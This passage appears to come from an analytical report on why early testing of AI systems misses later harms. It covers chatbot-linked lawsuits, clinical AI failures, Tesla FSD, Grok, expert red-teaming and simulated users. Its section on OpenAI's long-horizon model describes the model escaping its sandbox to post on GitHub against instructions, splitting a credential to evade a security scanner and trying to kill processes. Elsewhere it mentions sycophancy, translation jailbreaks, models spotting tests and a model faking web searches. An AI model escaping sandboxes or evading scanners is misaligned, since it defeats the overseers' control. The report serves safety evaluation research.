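*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested whether conversation length itself matters. The researchers took excerpts from 18 harmed users' conversations, had newer models write the next reply at each point, and had another model judge the replies. When they put 350 earlier messages in front of an excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

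This is evidence that a longer conversation changes what a model writes, not evidence about its users. The comparison may be imperfect, because the researchers could add 350 messages only to excerpts from late in long conversations, which may be harder cases. The effect did not come only from a model copying its earlier behaviour, because 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had been of the same harmful kind.

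Newer models do better in some respects, but they have not improved steadily. By this test, 32.3% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo were delusional, about 50% from GPT-4o and 15.6% from GPT-5.4. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4.7 produced twice as many replies expressing a personal bond with the user as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The scoring instructions came from the earlier study, where a different judging model using them agreed with human raters only 78% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

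OpenAI's own results seem more favourable. In October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the standard each test applied. OpenAI's results included conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm, and a model can refuse such requests reliably but still do too little for the person asking. Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in under 1% of replies but actively discouraged it in only 63%.

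Testing probably missed the harms of Bing and the newer models because it covered the wrong kind of use and was too short. According to Moore and colleagues, most tests of chatbots on mental health had looked at the quality of single answers. A more varied group of testers asking one question each would not have found a fault that appears only after hundreds of messages.

### Minors

Early cohorts rarely include minors, yet OpenAI's terms allow people to use ChatGPT from the age of 13. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship. None of the trials described above was designed to find out how this use affects them.

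Most of what is known about serious harm to minors comes from lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and his mother sued the company. The parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to take his own life. In a denial quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Raine's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

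Whether that use was foreseeable affects who should be in an early cohort. OpenAI admitted teenagers as users and already tested its models' answers about suicide, so it could have foreseen that a suicidal teenager might use the chatbot. It is harder to say whether the company should have foreseen how the conversations would develop.

A more recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy, and the family alleges that the chatbot drew him towards nihilism over the next three months and presented suicide in a harmful way. They say that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and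 that OpenAI did not alert anyone.

If the family's account is right, an early test would miss this harm mainly because it would be too short. Someone who observed Mathias for a month in 2025 would have seen a boy asking ordinary questions. He asked about ending his life more than six weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT, so that model's sycophancy can't be the whole explanation.

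Companies and regulators have begun to respond. Character.AI announced in late 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This closes the gap between early testers and eventual users by excluding minors from those conversations instead of including them in early testing. Like the exclusion rules in the RALES heart trial, the restriction protects people only while someone enforces it, and teenagers can give a false age. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Three months later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies.

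Better testing would not have prevented every harm to minors. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules, which allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta's staff had considered the behaviour and written it down as acceptable, so none of the four reasons explains this case.

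### People with an illness or impairment

Reuters also reported that month on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose mind had been failing since a stroke. He had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot with the personality of a flirtatious older sister. The chatbot told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He set out to catch a train, fell, and died of his injuries a few days later.

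The best explanation for missing this harm is that the wrong people tried the chatbot first. Meta labelled the messages as AI-generated, and a healthy adult would probably have taken the chatbot's claim to be real as role-play. Wongbandue's impairment made the same claim dangerous to him, so it was a harm modifier. We can't prove that he would have stayed at home without the invitation, but it is difficult to see why else he would have gone.

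Advice that looks ordinary can also be seriously dangerous to someone with a physical illness. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. Her parents' lawsuit, described in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, alleges that GPT-4o gave her a daily schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors.

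She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was an older one that is no longer available.

No court has ruled on the family's claims. If the reported messages are accurate, testers didn't need to have epilepsy to find the fault, because any doctor who read the schedule could have objected to it. The failure would then lie as much in what OpenAI tested, or in how it acted on the results, as in who did the testing. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.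 Early testers who ask mostly about other things, or who aren't seriously ill, would give a poor idea of those conversations.

### What the lawsuits can show

The number of lawsuits against OpenAI was still growing in late 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several of the families, announced three new ones on 16 October, including the Habib case. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the other two were brought for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic. A Californian man with bipolar disorder made a similar claim in July, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. IBTimes UK reports that the Wan case joins a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o.

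These lawsuits are valuable because families can produce complete chat logs, which researchers rarely see. But lawyers choose strong cases, and people don't sue over conversations that helped them. A verdict could establish that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, but not how common such deaths are or how many people in similar distress a chatbot had helped.

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 changes had reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, but it published nothing on whether users in distress fared better afterwards. To find out, it could have given the safer model to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest and compared the two groups. That would have deliberately left some people with a version the company believed to be worse, which is hard to justify for long. OpenAI would also have needed to record what happened to people outside the chat, because someone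 who stops writing to ChatGPT may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

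## Which AI failures came from new settings and hostile users?

Other AI systems have failed people who were neither ill nor in distress. The makers' early tests had missed where people would use the systems, what tasks people would give them, or what some users intended.

### Eye scans in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Google trained an AI system to detect this damage in photographs of patients from the United States and India. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from the Thai national screening programme. The images came from the relevant country and patients, but all were "gradable", or clear enough to assess, so the test left out the photographs most likely to cause problems.

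*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google's researchers then observed the system in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected any photograph below a certain quality. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also uploaded every image for analysis, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said her clinic could screen only 10 patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

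Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but a patient who can't take another day off work may then never see the specialist. An accuracy figure based only on gradable images leaves that patient out. If a system rejects 21% of images and is right about 95% of the rest, only 75% of patients get a correct answer that day. The earlier test left out these rejections, and its setting also had no dim rooms or slow connections.

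*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that the nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights if Google had studied the clinics before deployment. That is probably right, since anyone who spent a morning there would have noticed the lighting. In Google's defence, the field study was a limited trial, and it found the faults before any wide rollout. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients, in which the system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, which protected the patients, but clinics without such specialists can't assume they would do as well.

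### Sepsis alerts in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the Epic model's warnings for 27,697 patients. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below what the company had reported. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't, so random guessing would get 0.5.

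Part of the gap came from how Epic measured sepsis, which it identified from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called this imprecise, though he added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

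The setting also mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 in external validations of the original Epic sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A first trial at a hospital with few such patients would therefore have been misleading.

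The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, from 2022, can be tuned on each hospital's past records. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

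| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, but hospitals still can't rely on one another's results. Michigan misses 40% of sepsis cases at its cut-off of 14 and would miss more at Emory's cut-off of 37, while Emory's staff would get many more false alarms at 14. Even at Michigan's own cut-off, about seven of every eight flagged patients didn't have sepsis.

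The last column shows another gap, since the researchers excluded people who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using its scores then. The AUC figures therefore describe an easier task than spotting every case. They also measure predictions, not whether alerts helped patients survive.

Wong and colleagues observe that hospitals commonly use such tools without first testing them on their own patients. Staged exposure would have helped, since a hospital can run a model for a few months without showing clinicians its scores, then compare those scores with what happened to patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

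### Untrained users and other languages

According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with about 95% accuracy in the lab, but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers asked the questions. Written test cases usually include the symptoms that matter, but a worried person may leave one out or mention it only after the chatbot has reached a different diagnosis. Testing on more written cases would not reveal this fault, because it appears only when an untrained person describes the problem.

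Chatbots can also fail people who write in languages with little text online. They learn from far more text in English than in Zulu, for instance, and researchers have repeatedly found them less accurate in such languages. Safety training also carries over imperfectly, and some models that refused a dangerous request in English complied when researchers translated it into one of these languages. The size of the gap varies between models, and developers have worked to narrow it, so results from an older model may not hold for a new one. A company that tests mainly with English speakers would miss both problems. The failure to refuse matters even if the company has no customers who speak Zulu, because a hostile English speaker can use a translation tool.

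### AI Overviews and the question nobody had asked

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks or putting glue on pizza. Gizmodo received the glue advice itself, along with a suggestion that Barack Obama was Muslim. It pointed out that Google had tested the feature for months.

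Google's *AI Overviews*, a post about the feature's errors, reports that red teams had tried to make the feature fail, staff had run samples of typical queries, and Google had tried it on a share of live search traffic. The post explains that hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any website had discussed the question seriously. A satirical article had addressed it, and a company that makes geological software had republished the article. The system found the article and passed on its advice to eat rocks. The advice to use glue came from discussion forums, where people make jokes.

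Google's sample of typical queries was bound to miss failures on unusual questions. The live-traffic test was better in principle because it included whatever people typed, but it took place before people had a reason to ask such questions. Once screenshots spread, users tried the same questions and invented new ones, and some seemed to be looking for errors. Google also said that many of the shared screenshots were fake, including ones with dangerous advice about depression or leaving dogs in cars.

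Too small a test is a weaker explanation. Google counted fewer than one violation of its content policies for every 7 million different queries that produced an AI Overview. By the rule of three, it would have needed at least 21 million such queries for a 95% chance of seeing one, which is feasible for a company that handles billions of searches a day. But a person or software would then have had to notice the violation among 21 million answers. The violation rate is also Google's own count and covers only answers that broke its policies, so it doesn't measure how often AI Overviews were wrong without breaking those policies.

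Google made more than a dozen changes, such as drawing less on satire and forum posts and showing no overview for nonsensical queries. These changes address types of questions as well as the specific ones that went viral, which is sensible when users keep inventing new questions.

### Tesla's careful drivers

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, changes lanes and handles junctions but needs a driver who is ready to take over. In autumn 2021 the company began letting more customers into the beta, starting with those who had the highest safety scores. It calculated the scores from their driving, including how often they braked hard or followed other cars too closely. It then lowered the required score in steps, and in late 2022 it opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the feature.

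Starting with careful drivers was a reasonable way to protect other people on the road. However, it made the early crash record a poor guide to what would happen later, because the driver's attention is part of the safety system. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. If careful drivers fail to correct 1 mistake in 1,000, they will have one crash per million miles. If inattentive drivers fail to correct 1 in 50, they will have twenty, with exactly the same software. (These numbers are invented.)

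The score mostly measured how people drove when they were in control, which is a different skill from watching a machine drive. Attention also tends to fade as people get used to a system that usually works, which Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) calls automation complacency. The most careful drivers might not show it in their first month. Tesla also made it easier for later users to join by halving the monthly subscription price to $99 in April 2024.

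The crash record was also the wrong measurement because it missed faults that drivers corrected, as when an attentive driver brakes to keep the car from running a red light. Tesla could have learned a good deal from how often and why its careful drivers took over, even if none of them crashed.

In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* reported that the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The other 44 reports involved no crash, so a maker that counted only crashes would have missed them.

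A separate investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that limit what the car's cameras can detect. NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026, when it covered about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency said the available data raised concerns that the system might not detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. The setting matters here as well as the driver, because selecting early users by safety score doesn't guarantee that they will drive in fog.

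NHTSA has not concluded in either investigation that FSD caused these crashes. It can be hard to establish even what the system was doing. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that the driver in one of the most serious cases had overridden FSD. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but they have not confirmed that FSD was on.

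Digital Trends describes later owners who went beyond inattention and used plastic doll heads to fool the cabin camera, which checks that the driver is watching the road. A driver who worked hard for a high safety score is unlikely to have tried this.

### Users who want the system to misbehave

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early example of users attacking a product on purpose. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, some users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline.

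Microsoft said afterwards that it had tested Tay with diverse groups of users and had prepared for many kinds of abuse, though not this one. It also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China with tens of millions of users. Neither group included people who wanted to embarrass an American company in front of an audience.

The misuse of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was on a much larger scale. On 29 December 2025, Musk's social network X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many used it to make people appear undressed or in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

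The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children over eleven days. Software-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, and the group scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children must rest on roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. Vergnolle (2026), in the opinion article *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, presents 23,000 as a minimum, which is firmer than the method allows, though the total would be appalling even if it were half as large.

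A small test on ordinary users could have revealed the problem. If 65% of images are sexualised, the chance that ten random images include none is about 1 in 36,000. The share might have been lower in a small trial, because people on X could see what others were making and copy them. But even without a trial, xAI could have foreseen that some people would use a tool that edits photographs of anyone to make sexualised images.

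Vergnolle's account suggests that the companies were not looking for such harms. EU law requires X to assess its service's risks every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. According to internal documents reported in the press, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle believes the companies removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. If she is right, this case resembles Meta's rules on chatbots and children, and a better early cohort would not have changed the outcome.

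The companies narrowed access after the harm had occurred, the reverse of staged exposure. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. Charging for access made users easier to identify, but anyone willing to pay could still use the tool for the same abuse. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after the January changes. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) recounts Reuters' finding that Grok continued to produce sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

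In October 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, said it had gathered extensive evidence on X but had yet to decide whether the company broke the law. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, how X assessed the risk of illegal content before it appeared. It also found that X's age checks had let some unverified accounts see pornography, and X has since changed this. The EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December.

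### What vetted first users can show

AI companies often give a powerful new model to chosen organisations first. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Such users can be very good at finding faults. They give the model demanding work, know enough to recognise a bad answer, and usually have a contact at the AI company.

They are a poor source of information about misuse, because the vetting is meant to remove hostile people. An organisation with a contract and a reputation to protect has strong reasons to behave, and the developer knows who is responsible if it doesn't. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 eventual users would try to use a model to break into other people's computers. There would be 10,000 of them among 100 million users, and perhaps none among the employees of the first hundred organisations. Hostile users are then a missing group in the sense used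 earlier, and neither a larger vetted cohort nor a longer trial would show what they would do. (A vetted account can still fall into hostile hands if someone steals a password or an employee turns against the company, but a clean record doesn't say much about that either.)

The rule of three also fails for misuse, because hostile users don't act independently. They look for weaknesses and share what they find. If one person in a million discovers a way past a safeguard and posts it, everyone else's chance of getting past it quickly rises. Tay's attackers and Grok's users learned from one another in public. Three months without failures in a vetted group therefore doesn't give even a rough upper limit on the rate of misuse after release.

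### When employees were the right cohort

AI systems can behave dangerously even without a hostile user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these problems, but the company found them during limited, monitored internal use and paused access.

In one case, OpenAI had asked the model to work on a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent public posting, and submitted its work on GitHub. Earlier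 models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its commands. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole credential. It openly stated this purpose in its comments to the user. OpenAI's controls had mostly checked single steps, and each step might have looked acceptable on its own.

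Employees were a good cohort here because the harm depended very little on who was using the model. It depended on long tasks, a persistent model, and a computer with real credentials and restrictions, all of which OpenAI's staff had. A careful, well-meaning user could trigger the fault as easily as a careless one. Staff were also better placed than most customers to notice it, since they knew what the model was allowed to do and could examine the record of its actions. They probably gave it harder and longer tasks than later users would at first, so they may have met the problem sooner. In the Buzz trial, by contrast, the harm depended heavily on who the users were.

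OpenAI used these failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, including an attempt to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because the command timed out. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure because OpenAI designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but it could only know about what its monitor or staff noticed.

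Testing with employees still leaves important gaps. Customers' computers have different restrictions, and many customers will approve a monitor's warning without reading it. No employee was trying to use the model's persistence against someone else. Internal use also had consequences outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

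## Can expert testers, simulated users or past conversations replace missing users?

Employees were suitable testers for OpenAI's long-running model, but many harms depend on who the user is, and developers often have good reason not to recruit the people most at risk. Trying out an untested chatbot on a suicidal teenager, for example, would be indefensible. Developers instead hire experts to provoke failures, have one language model play a user while another answers, or run a new model on conversations that people had with an older one.

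### Expert testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it first guessed which areas were most dangerous, then picked people with research or work experience in them and adjusted the plan as testing went on. The company admitted that this favoured people with higher education or industry experience, and that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought that how it recruited researchers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

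The last of these admissions is the most serious. A company can recruit testers from more countries in the next round. But if it first decides which risks matter and then hires specialists in them, nobody in the group has the job of noticing something else. (The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off in 2025 had no test to attach their doubts to.)

How much the skew matters depends on the harm. A chemist with a doctorate is the right person to test whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, because hardly anyone else could tell whether the instructions would work. A psychiatrist testing whether a model will encourage someone's paranoia can recognise a bad reply but has to guess what the patient would have typed.

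Tests that look for the worst behaviour are also a poor guide to how often it will happen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, examined the company's "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Like an expert's questions, they are difficult by design. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content in actual use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in 7, about as often as chance would. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, failures on the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so they couldn't show a change.

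### Models that play the user

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, argue that human testers are slow and may rely on stereotyped attacks. Their alternative, SIM-VAIL, uses three language models. The first plays a user and is instructed to steer the chatbot towards a failure. It follows a written profile that combines one of five vulnerabilities (such as psychosis or depression) with one of six aims (such as getting a false belief confirmed). The second model is the chatbot under test, and the third scores the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 for how concerning they are. A conversation ends after ten exchanges, or earlier if the first model judges that the chatbot has failed.

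The researchers ran each of the 30 profiles three times against nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots did worst with simulated psychosis and mania, and their replies became more concerning as conversations went on. They did significantly better when the simulated user was a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims. Testing only with simulated healthy adults would have made the chatbots look safer than they were.

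Simulation can also find faults that a cooperative tester would miss. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated patients who wrote over WhatsApp to medical triage chatbots, which decide how urgently someone needs care. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the simulated patient to seek emergency help, but withdrew the advice when the patient played down the symptom without adding any medical information. Real patients also play down symptoms, so the fault was worth fixing even though the conversation was artificial.

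*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the method to slow harms. One model simulated 1,584 people, each in 60 sessions with a chatbot. Halfway through, some of these people had a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, and some later insisted that they were well. The study tested whether the chatbot would accept that claim without evidence. No early cohort could supply that many such histories in a few days. But the researchers chose how often each course of events occurred, and they warn against reading those frequencies as estimates of how often they happen to real people.

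### How lifelike the simulated users are

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate 488 of SIM-VAIL's exchanges. The clinicians thought 44% read as genuine, 36% were broadly plausible and only 1% were clearly artificial. These ratings show that a patient could have written the messages, but they don't measure how typical the messages are of patients. A set of entirely plausible conversations could still leave out most of what patients do.

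The results also depend on which models play the users and grade the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of the nine chatbots, 1.02, when it also played the users and other Claude models graded the replies. Its score worsened to 1.9 when an OpenAI model did both jobs. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that its lead was real, since the next best chatbot, GPT-5, had scored 3.02. They are probably right, but GPT-5's score came from the original set-up, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.

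Clinicians have found more specific problems with the simulated users in VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians generally found these users highly realistic. A later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), found that they mostly conveyed the level of risk in their instructions, but only a minority matched the intended level of disclosure, or how openly they spoke about that risk. Most of the others were off by one category. Clinicians also noticed that the simulated users repeated themselves. Errors in disclosure matter because chatbots are most likely to miss people who only hint at their risk.

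A simulated patient's history may also be more convincing than its conversation. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), reviewers rated simulated patients with alcohol use disorder who talked to AI therapists. The average rating was 4.27 for whether the events in the patients' lives made clinical sense, but 3.63 for whether the patients felt authentic.

None of these ratings compares the simulated users with real ones. Such comparisons are hard in medicine because real patients' conversations are private, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), which tests virtual patients for training medical students, compares them with human actors instead.

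Customer service is easier to study. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 problems, such as changing a flight, to the same AI agent. The table compares the people with GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
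| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might only write that they need help with a return. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems for people and up to 77.8% for simulated customers. A company that relied on the simulation with the highest success rate would have missed about two-fifths of the failures.

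Better models don't reliably simulate customers more realistically, and instructing them to behave more like a person didn't help much either. When Zhou and colleagues tested such instructions on 50 tasks, some habits became more lifelike, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The people used for comparison were an imperfect standard because they were paid to act out problems they didn't have and mostly came from one English-speaking American population. Zhou and colleagues say the findings may not extend to clinical conversations.

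Even if every simulated user were lifelike, the group could still be too uniform. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore sorts the behaviour of real and simulated users into clusters and compares how common each cluster is. This would reveal behaviour that the simulation lacks, but only if some of the real users in the comparison behave that way.

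### The Oxford study of medical advice

One study has directly tested whether simulated patients predict what happens to people asking for medical advice. In the volunteer experiment mentioned earlier, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use.

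The chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 45%, no better than the people who used their own methods. Participants left out details that mattered, and they didn't always pick out the right condition when the chatbot had mentioned it among other suggestions.

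Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model given the same descriptions. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, varied less, and gave only a weak indication of where real people would go wrong. A likely reason is that a language model knows a lot of medicine. A model playing someone with a sudden severe headache and a stiff neck will probably mention the neck, while a real person may not know that it matters.

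The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it in more or less detail. The chatbots are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user left out. But a developer would have to test that with people, because a simulated patient who volunteers everything gives the chatbot no reason to ask.

### Replaying past conversations

A developer with an existing product can avoid inventing users. OpenAI's researchers described a way to do this in December 2025 and have since tested it on several releases. Williams and colleagues set out the procedure:

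- Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
- Cut each one off after a message from the user, so that the old model's reply and everything after it disappear.
- Have the new model write the next reply.
- Use software to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
- After release, count again in real traffic and compare.

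A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user, and it is harder for the new model to tell it is being tested with replayed conversations than with expert tests or invented scenarios. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

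Replay predicted the correct direction for 12 of the same 13 changes, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts. The table shows some of replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, but they finalized these forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
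|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Failures on self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Failures on mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Pretending to search the web while using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. They did better where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but in one of those categories, emotional reliance, replay forecast a slight fall when the rate more than doubled.

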